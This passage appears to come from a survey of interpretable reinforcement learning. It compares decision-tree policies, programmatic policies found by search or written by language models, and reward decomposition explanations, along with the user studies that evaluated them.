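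Training a decision tree is less stable than training a neural network, because a change to the top test can send many states down different paths. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, eventually 128 times the initial amount. It also uses a neural network to estimate the expected return from each state, which helps to judge whether an action turned out well. This network doesn't act as a teacher, and the finished policy doesn't need it. When Marton and colleagues replaced it with a decision tree of the same architecture as the policy, the average return in cart-pole fell from 500 to 136.

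The returns below compare SYMPOL with trees cloned from a trained network, VIPER trees and hardened soft trees. They are averages over five training runs with five test episodes each, and higher is better. VIPER can't handle the continuous actions in the last two tasks.

| Policy | Average nodes | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 51 | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
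| Cloned tree, depth 5 | 60 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Cloned tree, depth 8 | 292 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| VIPER, depth 8 | not given | 480 | −75 | −169 | – | – |
| Soft tree | not given | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
| Soft tree after hardening | 17 | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Neural network | – | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

The pendulum results are the strongest evidence for SYMPOL. Hardening ruined a soft tree that had scored −310, while SYMPOL reached −323 with tests that were hard from the start. In lunar lander, the soft tree was 365 points behind the network even before hardening, so hardening was not the main problem. SYMPOL narrowed the gap to about 300 points. Marton and colleagues describe their method as free of "information loss", meaning that the tree they train is the tree they deploy, though it may still perform worse than a network.

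SYMPOL did relatively well in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where a tree can split on simple conditions, such as whether there is a wall ahead. In one grid with a gap in a strip of lava, it averaged 0.95, compared with 0.80 for VIPER at depth 8 and 0.76 for the network. In three of the other four grids, SYMPOL and VIPER were nearly equal.

The trees are fairly small, averaging 51 nodes, or about 25 tests and 26 leaves. That is more than the 16 leaves that Vos and Verwer allowed in their later work. The mountain car trees averaged 23 nodes, and Marton and colleagues could summarize one in a sentence: accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, with a force that depends mainly on its position.

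SYMPOL's advantage over distillation is less certain than the table suggests. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) also trained VIPER trees of depth 5 for lunar lander. Their trees averaged 87, while those of Marton and colleagues averaged −200. The set-ups differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 87 would put VIPER well ahead of SYMPOL. Even in cart-pole, published averages for VIPER range from 367 to almost 500. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) doesn't settle this, because it presents the SYMPOL comparison again.

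### Tests that combine several features

Panda and colleagues train oblique trees, in which each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. One such test can represent a diagonal boundary that single-feature tests could only approximate with a series of steps.

They also object to straight-through estimators, because the update follows the gradient of a different function from the one that chose the action, and the errors can build up over training. Their alternative, DTSemNet, is a neural network that makes exactly the same decisions as a hard oblique tree. For each test, the network subtracts the threshold from the weighted sum. The test is true if the result is positive, and the size of the result becomes the test's score. A leaf's total is the sum of the scores of all tests except those on its own path that came out the wrong way. The leaf that the tree would reach has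 no such tests, so its total is always the highest.

For example, suppose the first test gives 2 (true), and the test on its "true" branch gives −0.5 (false). The leaf for "true, then false" gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, while the leaf for "true, then true" gets 2 and the leaf for "false" at the first test gets 0.5. These totals change smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can train the tests without softening or rounding them.

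In lunar lander, DTSemNet trees of depth 5 had an average score of 252.5, compared with 245 for a neural network and 184 for oblique trees trained with straight-through estimators. In a small StarCraft II combat task, DTSemNet averaged 15.5 and the network 10.5. The networks had about as many trainable parameters as the trees, so these results don't show that oblique trees would beat larger networks. Panda and colleagues consider their trees unsuitable for images because they would need too many leaves.

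The better return makes each test harder to read. Marton and colleagues give two cart-pole tests for comparison. The first asks whether the pole's angular velocity is at most −0.8. The second, from a soft tree, depends on

−1.14 × position − 0.30 × velocity + 0.94 × angle + 0.11 × angular velocity + 0.99.

A reader can't rank features by their weights alone, because a weight's effect also depends on the feature's units and how much the feature usually varies. Lunar lander has eight features, so each test in an oblique tree has eight weights and a threshold. A full tree of depth 5 has 31 tests, or 279 numbers in total, and following one decision takes 40 multiplications.

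But a tree with simpler tests may have to be much larger. Panda and colleagues report that VIPER needed more than 1,300 leaves for a comparable return in lunar lander, while their oblique tree had 32. If the VIPER tree were balanced, each decision would take only 10 or 11 simple comparisons and would be easier to follow than one in the oblique tree, although the oblique tree is shorter to read in full. Panda and colleagues measured returns, not how well people understood either kind of tree.

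For continuous actions, DTSemNet also puts a linear formula in each leaf for every action dimension. In the continuous version of lunar lander, a tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, each with one formula per engine control, or two in total. These trees averaged 282, slightly above the network's 276, but a reader who reaches a leaf must still calculate the action from all eight features.

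## How are policies written as programs found?

A decision tree has no memory of earlier steps, so it can't keep track of where it is in a routine. A program can, and it can also calculate an action from a formula instead of picking one from a fixed list. Suppose a robot on a grid has to climb a staircase by repeating the same four moves. A program needs only a loop around four actions. A tree whose only inputs are whether the neighbouring cells are clear may not have enough information to pick the next move. But programs can take so many forms that finding a good one is harder than fitting a tree.

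### Languages and sketches

Researchers usually write programmatic policies in a domain-specific language, a small language made for one type of task. The language's grammar lists what each part of a program can contain. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) uses a language for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. A statement is an action, a loop, a condition with statements under it, or two statements in a row. There are five actions and five things the robot can perceive, such as whether the cell ahead is clear. The designer of the language therefore decides in advance what the agent can perceive and do.

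Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, use a language for control tasks in which the input is a history of sensor readings. The function "peek" returns a single reading, such as the latest one, and "fold" combines the last few, for instance by adding them up. In words, one of their programs for cart-pole is:

If the sum of the cart's recent positions minus the pole's latest angular velocity is above zero, push left; otherwise, push right.

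If the positions add up to 0.1 and the pole is swinging to the right at 0.3, the result is −0.2 and the program pushes right. If the cart has drifted further and the positions add up to 0.5, the result is 0.2 and the program pushes left.

Even a small language allows far too many programs to search, so Verma and colleagues add a sketch, a narrower grammar that fixes the general shape of the policy. Their main task was TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the policy uses 29 sensors to set the acceleration and steering. The sketch is built around the PID controller, a standard engineering device that has a target for one sensor and adds three terms: one proportional to the current gap between the reading and the target, one proportional to the sum of recent gaps, and one that responds to how fast the reading is changing. The sketch permits either a single PID controller or a test that chooses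 between two smaller programs of the same kind. The search picks the sensors, the tests and the constants.

Without the sketch, the search found no program within 12 hours that could finish a lap on either of two tracks. Much of the solution therefore came from the sketch, since a person had already decided that PID controllers should drive the car.

### Why small edits are a problem

In the Karel programming language, the program "while the cell ahead is clear, move" takes the robot to the end of a corridor. Changing "while" to "if" makes the robot stop after one step, so when the only reward is at the far end, the return falls from 1 to 0. A search that starts from the "if" version has no signal that changing one word would solve the task, and there is no program halfway between the two that would earn half the reward.

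The number of candidate programs also grows quickly with program length. With five possible actions and no loops or conditions, there are 15,625 programs that are six actions long and about 244 million that are twelve actions long.

Verma and colleagues report that the return varies irregularly from one program to the next, which makes it a poor guide for a search. When they searched for TORCS programs without a neural teacher, they found one that drove poorly on the easier track. On Aalborg, the harder track, 12 hours of searching produced no program that finished a lap.

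### Using a network to guide the search

Their method, NDPS (Neurally Directed Program Search), first trains a neural policy and then looks for a program that acts like it. It measures the distance between the two as

d = Σ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖,

where e(h) is the program's action after the history of readings h, e_N(h) is the network's action, and the sum runs over a set of recorded histories. This measure gives partial credit. If the network steers at 0.3, a program that steers at 0.2 is closer than one that steers at −0.5, even if both would crash later in the lap.

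In TORCS, the search goes as follows:

1. The network drives one lap while the researchers record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. The search lists program templates that the sketch permits, with blanks in place of the constants. It fills in the blanks to match the network, tries out a pool of the closest programs in the simulator, and starts from the one with the highest return.
3. The current program drives a lap. The network then labels each situation the program reached with the action it would have taken, and the search adds these examples to the recording.
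4. The search builds new templates by blanking out the program's constants and replacing some of its parts, with shorter templates first.
5. It tunes the constants of each template and keeps the program closest to the network.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the return stops improving.

NDPS tunes the constants with Bayesian optimisation. This technique uses the values tried so far to build a statistical model of how the distance depends on the constants, then uses the model to choose the next values to try.

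Step 3 uses the idea behind DAgger, which matters as much here as it does for trees. Without this step, the search again found no program that could finish a lap on either track.

The search can nest tests up to five deep. When two programs have lap times within a second of each other, NDPS keeps the one with fewer tests, because the car's starting position can cause a difference that small.

### A program that drives a car

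On Aalborg, NDPS produced a program for the accelerator that reads only two of the 29 sensors. One is TrackPos, the car's position relative to the middle of the track, and the other is RPM, the engine speed. If r₁ to r₅ are the last five RPM readings, with r₅ the latest, the program calculates

acceleration = 3.97 (T − r₅) + 0.01 Σ (T − r_i) + 48.79 (r₄ − r₅).

When TrackPos is between −0.001 and 0.001, the policy runs a PID controller with a target T of 0.44. Otherwise, it runs a separate PID controller with a target of 0.40.

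If the car is in the middle of the track and the last five RPM readings are 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, the target is 0.44.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Current gap | 3.97 × (0.44 − 0.42) | 0.079 |
| Sum of the last five gaps | 0.01 × (0.06 + 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02) | 0.002 |
| Latest change | 48.79 × (0.41 − 0.42) | −0.488 |

The total is about −0.41. The engine is still below its target speed, but the program eases off because the speed is rising fast. If all five readings had been 0.42, the total would have been +0.08. A rise of 0.01 between two readings changes the total as much as a gap of 0.12 from the target, so the last term often dominates. The program fits on three lines, but a reader has to do some arithmetic to notice how much the last term matters.

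The test on TrackPos has only a small effect. Both controllers have the same three coefficients, so their outputs always differ by 0.16 for the same readings. The program is in effect one controller that presses the accelerator slightly harder when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. When Verma and colleagues banned tests from the programs, the average reward per step on Aalborg fell only from 54.9 to 52.8.

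The steering program from the same track is a single PID controller with a TrackPos target of zero. The complete driver therefore uses two sensors, and neither measures the road ahead. A reader can conclude that the car never slows for a bend before reaching it, which would be hard to establish from a network's weights. Verma and colleagues did not test how well people understand such programs. They consider interpretability qualitative and hard to demonstrate by experiment, and they offer the programs themselves as evidence.

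### A teacher that adapts to the program

The NDPS teacher finishes training before the search begins, so it may drive in a way that no short program can reproduce. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROPEL, which keeps the network close to what a program can express. It starts from a program π and trains a network f to correct it. The combined policy is

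h(s) = π(s) + λ f(s),

where λ is a small number that limits the size of the correction. Because the network is trainable by gradient descent, the combined policy can improve even though the program can't be adjusted that way. PROPEL then searches for a new program that imitates the combined policy, discards the old one, and repeats the process. For example, if the program sets the acceleration to 0.30 and the network's correction is 0.5 with λ = 0.1, the next program should aim for 0.35. That is a much smaller step than copying an unrelated driver from scratch.

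The paper also gives a bound on how far the average program falls short of the best one, of order

σ √(1/T + ε) + β,

where T is the number of rounds, ε is the error in imitating the combined policy, and σ and β are the noise and bias in the network's updates. The imitation error does not build up from one round to the next. However, the proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, meaning that mixing two policies never costs more than the average of the two. Nothing guarantees this in car racing.

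PROPEL's published acceleration program has the same form as the NDPS program. It uses the same two sensors and two controllers, with targets of 0.45 and 0.39 and slightly different coefficients. But PROPEL was far more reliable. Verma and colleagues ran each method 25 times on each of five tracks. On the hardest track, the neural teacher and the NDPS programs that copied it each crashed in 92% of runs, while PROPEL's programs crashed in 16%.

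Some of this reliability probably came from PROPEL's starting point, a hand-written PID controller that was very slow but never crashed. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks.

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, find programs without a pretrained teacher. They object that earlier methods choose a program's structure greedily, and so can miss better structures. Carvalho and colleagues explain that Qiu and Zhu's language is differentiable, so gradient descent can train its programs directly, and that these programs are identical to oblique decision trees. Their tests are therefore as hard to read as those in Panda and colleagues' trees. Qiu and Zhu's programs can also solve a new task by combining skills that the agent has already learned.

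### Searching for programs with loops

Gradient descent helps less with loops, because changing one word can change everything that follows. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEAPS, a two-stage method that tries to make the search smoother by representing each program as a list of numbers.

In the first stage, which doesn't involve any particular task, Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random Karel programs and used 35,000 of them to train a pair of networks. One network turns a program into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the other turns the vector back into a program. The training also pushes programs that behave alike toward similar vectors, even if their text differs, so "repeat twice: move" and "move, move" should end up close together.

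In the second stage, LEAPS searches for a vector that solves a given task. It draws a sample of vectors, turns each into a program, and runs the programs to measure their reward. It then draws the next sample from around the best vectors, a technique called the cross-entropy method. The result is an ordinary Karel program, which runs without the networks.

LEAPS solved the staircase task completely, with a score of 1.00, while a VIPER tree scored 0.02. On a task in which Karel has to pick up a marker from every cell, LEAPS averaged 0.45, compared with 0.90 for a neural policy that saw the whole grid. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the lower score to the random programs from the first stage, most of which were shorter and simpler than the solution the researchers wrote by hand.

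Carvalho and colleagues questioned whether the learned vectors help. They searched the programs directly with hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods. The search starts with a random program and makes 250 variants, each by replacing a random part with a new one generated from the grammar. If a variant earns more reward than the current program, the search continues from that variant. If none does, it starts again with a new random program.

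When limited to a million program evaluations, hill climbing matched or beat LEAPS on all ten Karel tasks. One task gives a reward of 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a second room, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal in that room. LEAPS got stuck at 0.5, while hill climbing averaged 0.84. Carvalho and colleagues found better programs among the vectors they tested, but LEAPS's search missed them. They also ran hill climbing from 10,000 starting points in both the program space and the vector space. Searching programs directly was always at least as likely to reach a given score as searching vectors, and often much more likely.

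These results weaken the case for LEAPS, but they don't show that program search is easy. The programs had at most 45 symbols, and even hill climbing averaged only 0.65 on the hardest task. Few runs got past 0.5 on that task, so the search depended on being able to restart many times.

### Memory through modes

In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (2020), Inala, Bastani and colleagues use a different kind of program called a state machine. It has a few modes, each with a simple rule for acting, and conditions for switching between them. The current mode serves as the policy's memory.

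One of their state machines drives a car out of a tight parking space:

- In mode 1, the car drives forward and to the left. If it comes within 0.31 of the car in front, it switches to mode 2.
- In mode 2, it reverses to the right. If it comes within 0.33 of the car behind, it returns to mode 1.
- Once the car is far enough out of the space, it switches from mode 1 to mode 3, in which it drives forward and to the right until it is parallel to the lane.

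When the car is about halfway between the two parked cars, the correct action depends on whether it is moving forward or backward. The policy's mode distinguishes the two cases. The policy can also repeat modes 1 and 2 as often as the space requires, although nobody specified how many times.

The teacher here is a numerical optimiser rather than a neural network. For each of several starting positions, it uses a model of the car's motion to plan a fixed series of actions and how long each one lasts. The state machine is the student and learns to reproduce these plans. In the next round, the teacher adapts to the student, as in PROPEL, by searching for plans that still earn a high reward but are closer to what the state machine would do. In one example from the paper, the student's rewards from two starting positions rose from −0.30 and −0.36 in the first round to −0.15 and −0.04 in the second,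 where 0 is a perfect score.

Unlike NDPS and LEAPS, this method needs a model of how actions change the state. It also suits only small state machines. Inala and colleagues solved all of their tasks with at most four modes, and they note that the number of possible structures grows exponentially with the number of modes. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) extends the idea by replacing each mode's simple rule with a readable program, so a few modes can cover more complex behaviour.

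### Programs written by language models

More recent methods ask a large language model to write the candidate programs. They follow the pattern of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023 for making discoveries in mathematics. The researchers give the model a description of the task and some of the best programs so far. The model writes a new program, a simulator runs it and returns a score, and good programs go into a pool for later prompts. The model never controls the agent, so the final policy is ordinary code.

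Carvalho and colleagues' hill climbing replaces parts of a program at random, and most of the results are useless. A language model can instead propose changes that make sense for the task, because it was trained on a great deal of code, including code for controlling machines.

A language model may be less good at guessing exact numbers, so *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) uses a separate optimiser to choose them. The prompt contains two earlier programs, and the model may combine them, modify one or write something new, leaving the constants open as parameters. The optimiser then tries out values, runs each version for 1,000 steps in the simulator, and adds up the rewards. Without this separation, the search could discard a good program structure because of one bad number. NDPS also separated a program's structure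 from its constants.

*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) compares FunSearch with two similar methods, EoH and EvoEngineer, on lunar lander. Each method uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and develops a population of ten programs over 20 generations. If each generation adds ten programs, that makes about 200, far fewer than Carvalho and colleagues' budget of a million evaluations. The paper also reports results for a neural policy trained for a million steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and counts a return of at least 200 as a successful landing. Lunar lander is a common exercise, so GPT-4o's training data may include solutions, and a good program could come more from memorized solutions than from the search.

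A single score reveals little about why a program failed, so *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also shows the model images of the policy's behavior. The model can then work more like a programmer who watches a lander tip over and edits the code for tilting. The paper reports performance comparable to PPO on two standard control benchmarks. This is encouraging for tasks of this size, but it doesn't show that the approach would work for a walking robot or a policy that acts on camera images.

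In a game with several players, a program's score also depends on its opponents. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) handles this with a pool of successful Python policies. The language model keeps revising a new policy until it wins more than 60% of its games against the pool, and then the policy is added to the pool. In later rounds, the search starts from the three policies with the highest Elo scores, a rating based on wins and losses. Another component catches errors when the code runs so the model can fix them. Since the opponents come from the same process, a high win rate doesn't guarantee success against players with a different style.

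### What changes when the program is general Python

Python is easier to start reading than a specialised language. A reader doesn't have to learn what "peek" and "fold" mean, and a language model usually adds descriptive names and comments. Anyone who can program can run one function on its own, print the values it calculates, or change a line and see what happens. The policy can also use any loop, memory or arithmetic, so it isn't limited to what the designer of a language or sketch anticipated.

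People can improve a policy by editing its program when the program is short. Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts who knew some programming to improve LEAPS programs on three Karel tasks. Three edits raised the average return by 97%, and five raised it by 125%. The paper thanks three people for taking part, so the sample was tiny. The random programs that shaped the search had at most 44 symbols, in a language with only five actions.

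A policy written in general Python need not be that short. The main function may have five lines but call helper functions that run to hundreds. Reading only the main function gives a false sense of understanding, because a helper named "slow_down_before_landing" might fire the wrong engine in some states. Its name and comments don't affect what it does. Understanding the agent's behavior requires reading the helpers and any outside library code they depend on. The TORCS sketch prevented this problem by limiting programs to a few controllers and tests.

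*Code Evolution for Control* measures interpretability by lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. Both measures can reveal that a policy has grown too large if they include the helper functions, but neither shows how hard the calculations are to follow. For example, a formula with 100 weights has only one path and could fit on one line. Kohler and colleagues' measure of code size would count both the helper functions and the weights.

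General Python also makes it harder to prove anything about a policy. Because the NDPS acceleration program contains only arithmetic and one test, standard tools could prove a limit on how much its output changes when the RPM readings are steady. Loops of unknown length and calls to outside libraries can make such a proof infeasible.

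## What does splitting an agent's value estimates by reward component reveal?

Reward decomposition splits the number an agent uses to compare actions into parts, one for each component of the reward. It usually leaves the agent's rule inside a neural network, whereas decision trees and programs make the rule readable. Suppose the Q-function of a self-driving car gives 9 points for staying behind a lorry and 7 for overtaking it. The car stays behind, but the two totals don't show whether the danger of a crash was the reason. If the agent has learned separate Q-values for crashes, speed and lane position, a person can compare the two actions on each.

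### Why all components must follow one policy

Once the designer has split the reward into components, R = Σ R_c, the agent learns a Q-function for each component c. Since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values,

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

This equation holds only if every Q_c refers to the same policy. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, ensure this with the following update. When action a leads from state s to state s′ and earns r_c,

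Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)],

where α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total, Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′), in the new state. Every component uses this same action, even if a different one would earn more of its own reward.

Hybrid reward architecture (HRA), an earlier method designed to speed up learning, instead updates each component's value estimate using the action that is best for that component. Suppose the next state is a fork where turning left is worth 10 points on the first component and 0 on the second, and turning right is the reverse. The agent can only turn one way, so the fork is worth 10 points. HRA adds the first component's 10 for turning left to the second component's 10 for turning right, so it values the fork at 20. The agent would then choose the fork over a different road worth 15.

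A third method, SARSA, uses the action the agent takes next. The values for all the components are then estimated for the same policy, but that policy includes the random actions the agent takes to explore during training. The values can therefore be wrong for the finished agent, which no longer explores.

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their own rule converges to an optimal policy and to the correct value of every component. The proof covers agents that store their values in a table and try every action in every state infinitely often, so it doesn't extend to neural networks.

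They also compared the three methods in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, where they could calculate the correct values. The shared-action rule and SARSA both learned the optimal policy and almost exactly the right components. HRA's values remained far from correct. In the cell directly below a treasure worth 15 points, its agent kept moving into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, while the gold component added value to every other move because the agent could supposedly still fetch the gold. The grid world was an easy test of accuracy because the networks were linear and their input identified the agent's cell, so they worked much like a table.

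### Turning the differences into a reason

Juozapaitis and colleagues explain a choice by subtracting the components of one action from those of another. They call the result a reward difference explanation. In the lorry example, it might look like this:

| Action | Crash | Speed | Lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | −1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| B: overtake | −7 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| A minus B | +6 | −5 | +1 | +2 |

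Staying behind is better by 6 points for crashes and 1 for lane position, and worse by 5 for speed.

With ten or more components, a full list of differences can be hard to take in. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it by adding up the disadvantages of the chosen action and finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Here the total disadvantage is 5, and the crash advantage of 6 outweighs it alone, so the explanation omits lane position.

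The second step shows why all of the selected advantages are needed. It adds up the selected advantages except the smallest, then finds the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds this sum. Here only one advantage is selected, so the sum is zero and the loss of speed alone exceeds it. The resulting explanation is that avoiding a crash outweighs going faster.

The second step has more effect when there are more components. Suppose the differences are +6, +4, +1, −5, −2 and −0.5. The disadvantages total 7.5, so the explanation needs both +6 and +4 to outweigh them. It also includes −5 and −2, which together exceed the 6 points of advantage that would remain without the +4. It drops +1 and −0.5. If the chosen action is better on every component, there are no disadvantages to outweigh, and Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty.

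A small error in the estimates can change the stated reason. If the crash advantage in the driving example were 4.5 instead of 6, the agent would still stay behind, but avoiding a crash would no longer outweigh the lost speed by itself. Lane position would become part of the explanation, although nothing about the lane had changed.

### Faults that the components exposed

Juozapaitis and colleagues also split the reward in lunar lander into eight components. Four were for crashing, landing safely, using main-engine fuel and using side-engine fuel. The other four were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a reward for getting closer to the pad.

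The agents trained with the shared-action rule and with SARSA landed safely and consistently, but the shaping rewards almost entirely governed their decisions. Near the pad, where Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the crash penalty to matter most, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of the rewards for speed and distance. This reliance on the shaping rewards did not stop the agents from landing well, but it would become a problem if those rewards ever favoured an action that made a crash more likely.

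The HRA agent failed, preferring to leave its engines off and crash. The differences in component values between actions showed that this choice avoided the penalties for fuel, high velocity and instability. In this case, decomposition helped diagnose a fault that HRA itself had introduced by updating each component separately.

The components also allow a simple check on the estimates. A component that can only take points away should never have a positive Q-value, yet some of HRA's penalty components had very large positive ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the networks' weights. Adam could push a value slightly above zero early in training, and later updates then amplified the error. The sign of a single overall Q-value would not have revealed the problem, because that value combines gains and losses.

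The specialists in these case studies found faults using an interface they had built themselves, so the studies don't show that other people would notice the same faults.

### What people learned from reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four objects at each decision. One group saw only the game. The other three also saw saliency maps, bars for the agent's six reward components, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's action before they saw any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers.

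Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), but the difference for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a fault in the agent's value estimates. The agent never attacked a friendly object if it had another option, but the bars often showed large predicted losses from damage to friends even when it attacked an enemy. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and trace it to SARSA. During training, the agent sometimes attacked friends at random, and its estimates still included these losses. For example, if exploration hit a friend in 5% of steps and lost 100 points each time, the study's discount factor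 of 0.9 would give an expected future loss of about 45 points, which the trained agent would never suffer.

The bars accurately showed the numbers behind each choice, but those numbers were poor forecasts. The eight participants had noticed a real mismatch, though it didn't lead to bad actions in the game.

The explanations were less useful for prediction. Participants' accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. At three decisions, people who had seen both explanations did worst and people who had seen neither did best. Participants with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper on the same experiment, concludes that seeing both explanations placed a disproportionate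 mental load on participants.

Decomposition did better when the task was to judge what an agent valued. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), participants recruited online compared agents trained with different priorities and judged which of two rewards mattered more to each agent, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane. After exclusions, the highway driving study had 127 participants and the Ms. Pac-Man study had 159. Participants saw moments chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects states where the choice of action matters most. Half of the conditions showed these moments as short videos, and the other half showed still images with reward bars.

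In both studies, participants made significantly more accurate judgements in the two conditions with reward bars than in either condition without them. But they did no better overall when the bars were paired with HIGHLIGHTS than with random moments. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so its preferences were close. Participants ranked them correctly 55% of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, and 44% with bars and random moments. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the difference could be due to chance.

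This task suited reward bars very well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because participants had to compare the same quantities that the bars displayed. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values. They trained their agents with HRA, whose components may not match what the agent will earn. The studies therefore show that people can read an agent's priorities from the bars, but not that the bars helped anyone predict its actions.

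Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added a video of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action and then followed its policy for a few more steps. Their method, COViz, shows this alongside what really happened. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one type of explanation for three driving agents. In the second, 49 participants saw a different type for each agent. The table gives the share of comparisons between two rewards that participants judged correctly.

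| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Episode summary only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining the videos and bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies, while the difference between videos and bars was not significant. This is compatible with Septon and colleagues' result, because their combination changed only which moments people saw next to the bars, whereas COViz added new information about where each action led.

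Even with both explanations, participants got more than a third of the comparisons wrong. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last by preference, and 28 ranked the videos alone first. Participants in that study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped their scores, but practice can't explain the similar result in the first study.

### The cost in return and training

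In theory, splitting the reward does not reduce return. Juozapaitis and colleagues' rule chooses actions by the same total value as ordinary Q-learning and, for agents that store their values in a table, converges to an equally good policy. There is little practical evidence. Septon and colleagues trained one driving agent with separate components and one without, and their average rewards were in the same range. They also cite earlier work in which HRA improved performance in Pac-Man. In Juozapaitis and colleagues' experiments, however, HRA failed in both the grid world and lunar lander, so a poor update rule can severely reduce performance.

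Splitting the estimates also gives the agent more to learn. In lunar lander, eight components and four actions require 32 values for each state instead of four. Anderson and colleagues trained a separate network for each component. Septon and colleagues reduced the extra work by letting the components share their early layers.

Someone also has to choose the components. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) notes that earlier methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment to split the reward or did without it and performed worse. A split that an algorithm finds may also mean nothing to a reader.

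*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to split the reward into named components. The model receives the Python code of the reward function used to train a controller, along with a short description of the system, and rewrites the function to return each component separately. A program can check that the new components add up to the old reward, but not whether a name like "safety" describes its component well.

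### Splitting the estimates by time

A component's Q-value estimates how much of a reward the agent will receive, but not when. If a crash has a reward of −100, a crash value of −7 could mean a 7% chance of crashing immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, it could also mean a certain crash about 265 steps from now.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, modify the agent's own estimator to predict each of its next N rewards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* splits the expected rewards both by time step and by component:

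Q(s, a) = Σ_h γ^h Σ_c R_{h,c}(s, a),

where R_{h,c}(s, a) is the expected reward of component c after h steps. The method learns the expected total over the first step, the first two steps, and so on. Subtracting each total from the next and removing the discount gives the expected reward at each step.

The paper demonstrates this with a simulated taxi that must pick up and drop off a passenger without running out of fuel. On each move, the taxi uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, it would probably pick up the passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger only after about 18 steps. The time split shows at what fuel level the taxi changes its plan, which a list of reward totals would not show directly.

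In another state, the taxi's preferred move led to a quick pickup and drop-off but had about a 50% chance of leaving the taxi out of fuel at the sixth step. Refueling first was about as risky and took longer. Someone who saw only that the preferred move had the higher value would not know that the taxi was in so much danger.

These estimates come from predictors trained on a finished policy, so they don't choose the taxi's actions and could describe them wrongly. The researchers compared them with exact calculations and found a mean squared error below 0.001 for every type of event. But there were serious errors for actions the policy did not choose: the largest error, averaged across training runs, was 0.34 for the predicted probability of running out of fuel and 0.78 for that of moving. Explanations that contrast the chosen action with an alternative depend on these predictions. The paper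 describes the explanations as reliable, which fits the typical case better than the worst one, and the researchers did not test them with users.

### What accurate values still leave out

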